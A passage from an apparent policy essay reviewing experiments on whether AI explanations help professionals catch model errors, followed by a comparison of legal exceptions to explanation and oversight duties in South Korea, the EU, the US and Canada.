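With the biased models, the heat maps made no statistically significant difference. The data are compatible with anything from a harm of 2.7 points to a benefit of 7.2 points, but even a 7.2-point benefit would not make up for the damage from the biased models.

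One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heat maps therefore contained a warning, but most of the harm remained. To use the warning, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area had nothing to do with pneumonia and conclude that the model was unreliable.

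*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, comes closer to the loan example. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. One group decided without AI recommendations. Another got recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

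The researchers told the third group that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also used weights from LIME to show how each characteristic had counted. The sample screen has two plus signs next to "Male" and two minus signs next to "Female".

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair model, while those who used the generic model discriminated against women. They picked up the model's bias even though the professionals often rejected useful advice. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

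Everyone who got recommendations also got explanations, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. But it casts doubt on the idea that professionals will resist a discriminatory model once they can see how it discriminates. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override its recommendations.

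Explanations may also affect cases in which the officer does not use the model. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had lay people play an investment game and property experts estimate prices for German apartments. (Kevin Bauer is not the Bauer who modelled payments for failed oversight.) Some participants decided alone, some saw predictions and others saw predictions with feature attributions. *(Tho)roughly Explained*, a summary from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, reports that people seemed to show confirmation bias when they changed their beliefs, and that they tended to apply the patterns they had learned to other areas. A loan officer who already distrusts self-employed applicants could become more distrustful after reading that self-employment counted against one of them.

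### Doctors using language models

The first trials with language models found little benefit. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

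Two experiments from 2026 found larger gains. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group had no help, and each of the others saw GPT-4's answer in a different form: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

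The group with step-by-step reasoning did best, 12.2 percentage points above the unaided group and 7.2 above the group with the single answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the single answer and 80.0% with the list.

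Part of the gain came from the model, which diagnosed 80% of the patients correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for this difference in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the patients for whom the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, but they point out that this test leaves out the cases where the help mattered most.

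The list's poor result matters because listing several possibilities seems like a good way to keep doctors open-minded. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the radiologists stopped looking for other possibilities because a list of five seemed complete.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites passages for its answers. These citations don't explain how the model reached an answer, but they give physicians something to check. The researchers asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and rated whether its citations supported it. They could then change their own answers.

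Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they responded to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported its answer:

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

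In the second row, the one that matters for oversight, physicians almost always resisted bad advice when they found no support for it and usually gave in when they thought they had found some. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so those already convinced by an answer may have rated its citations generously.

The published counts also show that CORA alone would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in 92. The physicians made 215 errors without it and 128 with it, so it clearly helped them. But if the physicians are treated as CORA's overseers, they raised the number of errors from 92 to 128, the same pattern as in the invented example. The experiment therefore supports using CORA to improve doctors' decisions, but weakens the case for relying on doctors to correct its errors.

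CORA used Llama-4 Scout in this trial. With GPT-5, it answered 93% of similar questions correctly in separate tests. To improve on that by overriding CORA, a doctor would have to be about 13 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same two-sided result in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combined more than 100 other experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a Hedges' g of −0.23 (the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores). Working together helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

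Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have now repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. By late October, they had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI clearly outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these effects would mean a gain of about 5 points and a loss of 3.5. The estimated loss is based on far less data, because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone.

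In the new analysis, AI assistance improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI gave an explanation. This is the most favourable large-scale result for explanations so far, but the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in ways that also affected performance, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. People can also improve more over working alone solely because they trust a good model more, as in the example with 98 errors.

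A more direct test compares people who see an output with an explanation to people who see the same output without one. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite an earlier meta-analysis that made this comparison and found no additional benefit from explanations. In their own experiment, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made the participants' decisions more accurate, but also made them follow the system's advice more often, whether or not it was correct.

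### When checking costs less than redoing the task

A few experiments did find that explanations helped people reject wrong answers. The most plausible reason is that these explanations made the answers cheaper to check. An overseer with limited time has reason to check an output if

chance that it is wrong × value of correcting it > cost of checking

Suppose 5% of the network's outputs are wrong, and correcting one is worth an hour of the loan officer's time. A check that catches every error is then worth three minutes of her time on average, so a 20-minute reassessment of the whole application is not worthwhile. But if the explanation gives one decisive fact, such as a missed payment in March, and she can look it up in two minutes, checking it may be worthwhile.

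Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared two tasks that differ in this respect. In one, people worked out the missing panel of a visual pattern. In the other, they answered verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose questions for both tasks so that the AI answered six out of ten correctly. Each group had 20 people.

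On the logic questions, people who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and people who also saw its written explanation got 72.5% right. Those who saw the explanation corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't, and also followed more of its correct ones. On average, they made 2.75 errors in ten questions, while the AI made four. This is useful oversight by the measure above, and few other experiments have found it.

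On the visual puzzles, people with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the wrong answers and were no more accurate than people who saw the answer alone. In a separate test with 27 people, explanations raised confidence without raising accuracy.

A reader can check a verbal argument by comparing each step with the text of the question, whereas to check a written description of a visual pattern, she more or less has to find the pattern herself. The effort of checking would therefore explain the difference well, but the experiment does not prove that it does. The explanations for the logic questions came from ChatGPT-5 and those for the puzzles from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, so the logic explanations may have been better.

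What happens when people cannot check at all? Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people with a high school education difficult science and maths problems from an Indian entrance exam. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Their results imply the following acceptance rates:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
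|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides really help people tell right from wrong. The second claim is too strong, because people who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who saw both sides. Each group had 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 53% to 47% could be chance. No format made people close to reliable at judging answers they could not verify.

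The effort required for checking also helps make sense of the citations in Chanda and colleagues' trial. *Is That Clear?* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that explanations can increase reliance, while sources can help people reject wrong answers. A physician who opens a citation and finds that it doesn't support the answer learns something important with little effort. But a passage can seem to support a wrong answer, and then the quick check gives her false confidence.

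A list of facts about the applicant is therefore more useful to the loan officer than a list of weights. She can compare "two missed payments" with the bank statements, but nothing in the file lets her check that income contributed 0.20 to the risk. A list of facts will mostly help her find mistakes in the data, and will do little to reveal that the network counts a correctly recorded fact too heavily against the applicant.

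### Time pressure and expertise

Even an easy check takes time. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, a 2026 paper on advice from language models, people are especially likely to skip independent checks when under mental strain. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* argues that some clinicians would need a lot of time to understand a model well enough to trust it. If the bank cuts the time per file from ten minutes to three after installing the network, the officer may never open the explanation.

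Expertise helps overseers catch errors, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

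| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. An employer who looked only at those cases would not discover how rarely the least experienced readers corrected the system's mistakes. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

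An overseer also needs enough confidence to disagree with the AI. In Cohen and colleagues' test with 27 people, each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This confidence helps only if the overseer has it in cases where her own answer is right. The experienced professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study often ignored the AI's advice and lost money as a result.

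### Stated uncertainty as an alternative

A provider can state how likely an output is to be correct instead of explaining it. These estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the outputs with a stated probability of 80% turn out to be correct. The provider can test this on past cases without understanding how the model produced its outputs.

Such estimates could help the overseer by telling her where to look. Take the 1,000 cases with 100 errors again, and suppose the system marks 200 of them as uncertain. If its estimates are good, these might contain 70 of the errors. The overseer reviews only these 200, and is no more skilled than before. She corrects 40% of the 70 errors, which is 28, and wrongly overrides 5% of the 130 correct outputs, which is 6.5 on average. That leaves 78.5 errors instead of 105, and she has reviewed a fifth as many files. (Uncertain cases may also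 be harder for her, which would reduce the gain.)

Cohen and colleagues calculated how well a version of this would have worked on their visual puzzles. Their rule kept the AI's answer when its top option was much more probable than the second, and otherwise used the person's answer. This would have produced 69.5% correct answers, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the probabilities and decided every puzzle themselves. The calculation used that group's answers, and the researchers did not test the rule on new people. But the result fits the finding in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis that people and AI do better when they divide the work.

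Displaying only the probabilities seems less effective. On Cohen and colleagues' logic questions, people who saw them got 47.0% right, about the same as people who saw only the answer. Zhang and others, cited by Palod and colleagues, found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. If ten outputs each have an 80% probability of being correct, about two are wrong, and the probability does not help anyone find them.

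The confidence levels that language models express in words are often too high. Uncertainty estimates also miss mistakes that a model makes consistently. Confidence may be high even when a model rates everyone over 80 as likely to have pneumonia, or when a credit model penalises women. If the loan officer reviews only the uncertain cases, the bank decides the others automatically, which makes it harder to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

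### What experiments miss about daily work

Nearly all of these results come from people who spent about an hour on invented or old cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from written cases or structured tasks. Doctors in such studies cannot examine the patient, so they lack some of the independent evidence that might lead them to reject bad advice when treating real patients.

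Errors are also much more common in experiments than in practice. The AI was wrong in 40% of Cohen and colleagues' questions and half of Palod and colleagues' problems, because researchers need enough errors to study. A loan officer may see an error in one application in twenty, or fewer. That could make her less alert, which an hour-long experiment would not reveal. But over several months she might learn which applications the network handles badly, if somebody tells her how her decisions turned out. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they did not get this feedback.

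Data from real workplaces are scarce. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington, who has studied how people respond to biased AI advice in hiring, said that "getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible", according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, so her team simulated the applicants and the AI's recommendations.

The best field evidence on overrides still comes from Allegheny County. Child-welfare workers there could check the risk scores against other information, so their success in resisting faulty scores also fits the idea that ease of checking matters. It provides little evidence about whether explanations help overseers catch errors.

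*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real medical care that compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two apart, which is indirect evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison does not show how often the chatbot was wrong, or whether the doctors noticed.

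A bank could collect better data from its own records, at least when an officer reverses a refusal. The bank then makes the loan and eventually learns whether the applicant repays. If 95 of 100 such applicants repay, when the network predicted that only 75 would, the officer probably knows something that the network's prediction did not reflect. The bank could then randomly give explanations to half its officers and see whether those officers' reversals turn out better. It would still learn nothing about the refusals that officers should have reversed but didn't.

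## Exceptions and graded duties already written into law

The case for waivers and graded duties depends partly on whether lawmakers can keep exceptions narrow. Several laws and official guidelines already contain exceptions, so one can check who decides when they apply and what they encourage companies to do. Some apply when an explanation is technically impossible. Others cover a particular use or technology, or depend on how much a decision affects people or how easily a professional can check it. US credit law is a useful comparison because it has no exception for complex models.

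### South Korea: explanation within technical limits

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act places extra duties on companies that offer "high-impact" AI, its rough counterpart to the EU's high-risk category. These companies must meaningfully explain the system's outcomes and the key criteria behind them, and summarise its training data, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* notes that the duty to explain applies only "within technically feasible limits".

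The extent of the duty depends on what has to be feasible. Suppose a Korean bank uses the small network from the loan example. The bank doesn't have to say what each hidden unit means, because nobody can. It can still change an applicant's balance, run the network again and report the result. If the bank replaces the network with a language model that reads bank statements, it can explain less, so choosing a more opaque model reduces its duty.

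Under a stricter reading, the exception would depend on what is feasible for the task. A points score usually predicts defaults almost as well as a black box, and people can read it, so a full explanation of loan refusals is feasible and the bank could not rely on the exception. The first reading seems more natural because the clause concerns results that the company's own AI has produced. The clause also does not require the company to show that it tried a simpler model, whereas the proposed waiver for banks would.

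The clause doesn't appoint anyone to decide what is feasible. In practice, the company decides first, when it draws up its explanation plan, and an official may question that judgment in an investigation. The Seoul firm Anguk Law Offices notes that the records companies must keep may become critical then. Publicity may also act as a check, since the draft decree would require companies to post the main points of their explanation standards and methods on their websites, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. If one lender explains its refusals and a competitor with similar data claims that this is impossible, the regulator has a reason to question that claim.

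Official guidance could narrow the exception further. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* reports that a government agency published practical guidelines on high-impact AI on the day the Act took effect. The Act has little detail on which company in the supply chain each duty falls on, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. This matters because a company that rents a model may be unable to give an explanation that the company that trained it could give.

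Critics doubt that anyone will test these claims soon. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argued that the draft decree made the law's regulatory functions largely symbolic by delaying the law's consequences and minimising its reach. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025), civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry complained that it would make Korean AI less competitive.

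### Uses that the EU exempts

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has no feasibility clause, but it excludes some uses. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists these as AI systems used as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Such systems usually protect a network rather than assess individuals, but if one cut off power to a street during a shortage, a resident on a home ventilator could not use Article 86 to find out why.

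Other EU laws and national laws can add exceptions, as long as these comply with EU law. For example, a country might exempt systems that help police judge the reliability of evidence, because an explanation could reveal an investigation. Article 86 doesn't specify acceptable grounds for exceptions or require them to expire. The Court of Justice rejected Austria's general exception for trade secrets under the GDPR, which suggests that it might also reject some blanket exceptions to Article 86.

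Article 6(3) contains a much wider exception. It lets a provider decide that a system in a high-risk area is not high-risk, on the grounds that it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. Article 86 then doesn't apply, and neither do the duties to make the system interpretable and provide for oversight. Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025), in *Explain Yourself*, expect authorities to read this exception narrowly, and stress that a system doesn't qualify just because a person is in the loop. The exception also never covers systems that profile people.

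The bank's network therefore can't qualify, since estimating whether a person will repay a loan is profiling. A program that only sorts scanned documents into folders probably qualifies. A language model that summarises an applicant's letters for the loan officer is harder to classify. If the summary describes the applicant as unreliable, the model has assessed her, even if the provider calls this preparatory work. The European Commission published draft guidelines with examples of such difficult cases on 19 May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

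Evans and colleagues point out that a deployer may disagree with a provider that claims the exception. The bank then has to work out whether it has enough information to meet its own duties, although the provider denies owing it any. Outsiders will find such claims hard to check. EDRi's joint position paper *The AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that this summer's amendments kept the duty to enter these systems in a public database. But the entry no longer has to include the provider's reasons for exempting itself or the countries where it sells the system. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had urged the European Parliament to reject the amendments. It still counts keeping the entry as a partial success, because the Commission had proposed to abolish it.

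The amendments also make some duties depend on the size of the company. According to EDRi, firms with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover under €150 million can now use simplified technical documentation. A firm's size has little to do with how badly its software can harm an applicant, though a small firm may well need help with paperwork. The bank that buys the software may also get less information about it.

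### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) concerns systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces on camera with a watch list. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

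In a made-up example, a system at a railway station wrongly matches 100 people a year to a watch list, and an officer who checks the matches confirms 30 of them. If a second officer is just as likely to confirm a wrong match but judges independently, both confirm 9. If the second officer knows what the first decided and goes along with it two times out of three, both confirm 20, which is why it matters that the Act requires separate checks.

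The second check causes more true matches to be missed. If each officer wrongly rejects 10% of them, two officers together miss 19%. Two checks also take longer, and a suspect may have left the station by then. So there can be good reasons for an exemption in urgent cases.

But the exemption isn't limited to urgent cases. The European Commission's edition of the article doesn't require lawmakers to produce evidence of disproportionality or revisit their decision. The exemption also covers the public authorities that are probably the main users of such systems, and a false match may lead them to arrest or deport someone. The systems' opacity doesn't justify the exemption either, because an officer can compare two faces without knowing how the system measured them. One overseer must still be able to check and override each match, because the rest of Article 14 still applies. No country has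 needed the exemption yet, since the article takes effect only in December 2027.

### Why exclusion from US bank guidance is not permission

On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (which carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them.

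The guidance therefore covers a points score that an algorithm fitted to past loans, but not a language model that reads the same applicants' letters. Leaving a model out of guidance doesn't change the law, so a bank can't avoid its legal duties by choosing the language model. Banks must still operate safely and soundly, and lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit.

The new guidance imposes no enforceable duties even on the models it covers, and the OCC states that it won't criticise a bank for departing from the guidance. The document advises banks on how to test and monitor ordinary credit models, but not language models. A bank that uses a language model is still responsible for what goes wrong.

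The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors such systems and who challenges their results. It also notes that the US Government Accountability Office classified the 2011 guidance as a rule for the purposes of congressional review, although it was labelled guidance. The piece supports dropping a framework that did not suit language models, but criticizes the regulators for not replacing it.

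The exclusion has no end date. The regulators said they would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. That request could lead to new guidance but wouldn't itself bring these models into scope. For now, cautious banks may avoid language models because they can't tell what examiners will expect, and others may treat the exclusion as approval.

### Canada: duties that rise with impact

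Article 14 of the AI Act makes oversight depend on a system's risk, autonomy and context, but largely leaves the provider to work out how. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions uses a questionnaire to sort systems into four levels, from little impact on people (Level I) to very high impact (Level IV).

The government amended the directive in 2025. The table shows requirements that appear both in the 2023 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and in the draft amendments set out in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024):

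| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A general one, published | An individual one with every refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person | A person |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval to operate | (see below) | (see below) | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

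The 2023 text required no special approval for Levels I and II, but the draft requires approval from the senior official in charge of the programme. The draft also adds that individual explanations must cover how officers used the output and the main factors behind it, such as the weights in a score.

The duty to explain a refusal therefore begins at a lower level than the duty to have a person decide. At Level II, a machine may refuse someone a benefit, but the department must tell her why. Higher levels add reviewers, training and approvals, but the explanation owed to the applicant stays the same. Giving applicants an explanation fits the evidence that overseers often miss errors, since the applicant may know best what is wrong with her file.

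No level exempts a department on the grounds that its model is too complex to explain. A department that can't comply must apply for an exception. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the department names the requirement and explains why it can't meet it. Two senior officials in the department approve the request and send it to a government-wide review board. This process is the nearest existing equivalent to an explainability waiver, and it puts the burden of justification on the department requesting it. The guide gives no criteria for granting an exception and mentions no expiry date.

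The directive covers about 97 federal institutions but not the Canada Revenue Agency. It also excludes national security systems, although the guide recommends that departments comply as far as security allows. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. The directive does apply when an officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid it by having an officer sign off.

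### How Canada calculates the level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, asks 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Another 41 questions concern safeguards and are worth up to 77. If a department gets at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool takes 15% off its risk score. The level depends on the result as a share of 169:

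level share = risk points ÷ 169, or 0.85 × risk points ÷ 169 with strong safeguards

Up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

Suppose a system for deciding benefit claims gets 90 risk points, or 53%. This puts it at Level III, so a person must make the final decision. If the department has 62 safeguard points, it passes the 80% mark, and the system's score falls to 76.5, or 45%. The system is then at Level II and may refuse claims without a person. Canada thus accepts good safeguards in place of human decisions, but a department that adds safeguards later must complete a new assessment before they count.

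Opacity raises the score because one group of questions covers whether the algorithm's outputs can be explained. That group also covers other matters, such as whether the system keeps learning, and is worth at most 15 points, or 9% of the total. Opacity will therefore move a system up a level only if its score is already close to the boundary. Departments also gain safeguard points when a system produces reasons for its decisions.

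The questions about impact and the type of decision are together worth 60 points. A system with the maximum on both and no other points would score 36%, which is only Level II. This case is unlikely because real systems also get points for their data and design. Still, a system's level depends a good deal on things other than how much it affects people.

A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which rewards it for not knowing. Suppose the department in the example bought its system from a company that won't disclose how it works, and its "unknown" answers lower its score by 6 points, from 90 to 84. That is just under 50% of the maximum, so the system drops to Level II without any extra safeguards. Giving unknown answers the highest score would encourage departments to ask their suppliers for the facts.

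### Clinical software that a doctor can check

A US rule for medical software turns the usual exception around by giving lighter treatment to systems that people can check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four conditions, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then has no need to review it:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
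- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to health professionals.
- It lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and test results behind its recommendation may qualify, but a network that flags tumours on scans can't, however good its explanations are, because it analyses images.

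In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It had treated such software as a device, but it now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues gives this change some support, because radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when the model gave them a list.

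The rule gives developers a commercial reason to make their software checkable. But developers make the first decision about whether their product qualifies, and they may be tempted to present a basis that looks convincing. A language model can cite a guideline that had little to do with how it reached its recommendation. This does no harm if the doctor checks the guideline and it supports the advice. In Chanda and colleagues' trial, though, physicians usually abandoned correct answers when a citation seemed to support the system's wrong one. The exemption would be safer if developers had to test whether doctors reject wrong recommendations after reviewing the basis for them.

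### US credit law: reasons without an exception

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give applicants the specific main reasons for refusing credit, or tell them they can ask for these reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. There is no exception for complex models.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender must give its reasons for refusing an applicant even if its algorithm is too complicated or opaque to understand. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) concluded that lenders that use AI may not pick reasons from the CFPB's sample checklist if these don't accurately reflect why they refused the applicant.

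The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed them as withdrawn in April 2026. The bureau's grounds for the withdrawals were general and did not include a finding that complex models deserve an exception. As the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises those grounds, nobody may rely on guidance that goes beyond the law, and the bureau should reissue lawful guidance only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance.

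Withdrawing the circulars didn't repeal the duty they interpreted, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. Venable expects federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits to continue to show lenders what the law requires (*CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025). But Morgan Lewis reports that the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025, so a US lender with a black-box model has the same duty as before but probably faces less risk of enforcement by the bureau.

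Even this strict duty leaves lenders some choice. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender that uses a credit score to find its main reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Take the linear score from the first section, where 94 points were enough for a loan and the woman had 74. The averages are made up, and everyone has 16 points for age:

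| | Income points | Balance points |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 50 | 8 |
| Average of those who just passed | 54 | 24 |
| Average of all applicants | 62 | 14 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 4 points short on income and 16 short on balance, so her balance is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 12 short on income and 6 short on balance, so her income is the main reason. The lender can report both factors when there are only two, but with thirty, the choice of comparison may determine which ones appear in the letter. So a law without exceptions can guarantee that the applicant gets true reasons, but the letter may still leave out the most useful one.

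### What each rule encourages

The table compares the rules by who first decides whether a lighter duty applies and how they treat opaque models.

| Rule | What leads to a lighter duty | Who decides first | Effect of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Technical limits | The company | Less to explain |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Little influence on the decision | The provider | None |
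| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Policing, migration, border control, asylum | Lawmakers | None |
| US bank guidance | Generative or agentic AI | The regulators | No guidance for some opaque models |
| Canada's directive | A low score | The department | A slightly higher score |
| US clinical software | A basis the doctor can review | The developer | Full device rules |
| US credit law | No exception for complexity | Nobody | The lender must still give reasons |

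South Korea's rule gives companies the most direct incentive to use opaque models, at least if feasibility depends on the model a company has already chosen. The US rule for clinical software instead encourages explainable models, and US credit law gives lenders a reason to avoid models they can't explain. Canada's directive also discourages unexplainable models, though its scoring makes little difference. Its uniform duty to explain every refusal from Level II upwards probably matters more.

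Under most of these rules, the party that benefits from the lighter treatment initially decides whether it qualifies. That may be unavoidable, because no authority could examine every system in advance. The important safeguard is requiring that party to record its reasons where others can see them. Canadian departments must publish their assessments, while EU providers must register their exemptions but no longer have to publish their reasons. If a company claims that an explanation is technically impossible, it should have to show which simpler models and explanation methods it tried, because the company, unlike the applicant, has the model and the data.

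None of the exceptions has a fixed expiry date, though some can narrow. South Korea's should narrow as explanation methods improve, if someone rechecks the company's claims. Canadian departments must review their assessments regularly. In the EU, by contrast, credit systems already on the market when the delayed duties begin may stay exempt. EDRi warns that this encourages providers to sell their systems before the deadline. The exemption also discourages them from later replacing an opaque model with a readable one, since a significant design change would end it.

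### Evidence of how companies and agencies use the rules

There is little evidence of abuse so far, mostly because the rules are new or not yet in force. But an organisation can also miss a duty by mistake when the duty depends on the organisation's own classification. Britain's data protection regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably making hiring decisions by machine alone without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. As a result, they didn't know they needed the safeguards that apply to such decisions. Providers that rely on Article 6(3) could make the same kind of mistake.

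In Canada, federal departments are supposed to publish their assessments, but only some are available, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register*. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration department. That department could be automating more decisions than others, or it could be better at publishing its assessments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced the government's first public register of its AI systems, which may help outsiders find systems that lack an assessment.

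Authorities have enforced the duty to explain where no exception applied. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to properly explain automated refusals of credit card applications to customers who asked. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000* (2025) presents the case as a practical result of the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings. The customers' requests gave the authority something concrete to investigate. An exemption that a provider grants itself may go unnoticed, because applicants with no right to an explanation have less reason to ask for one.
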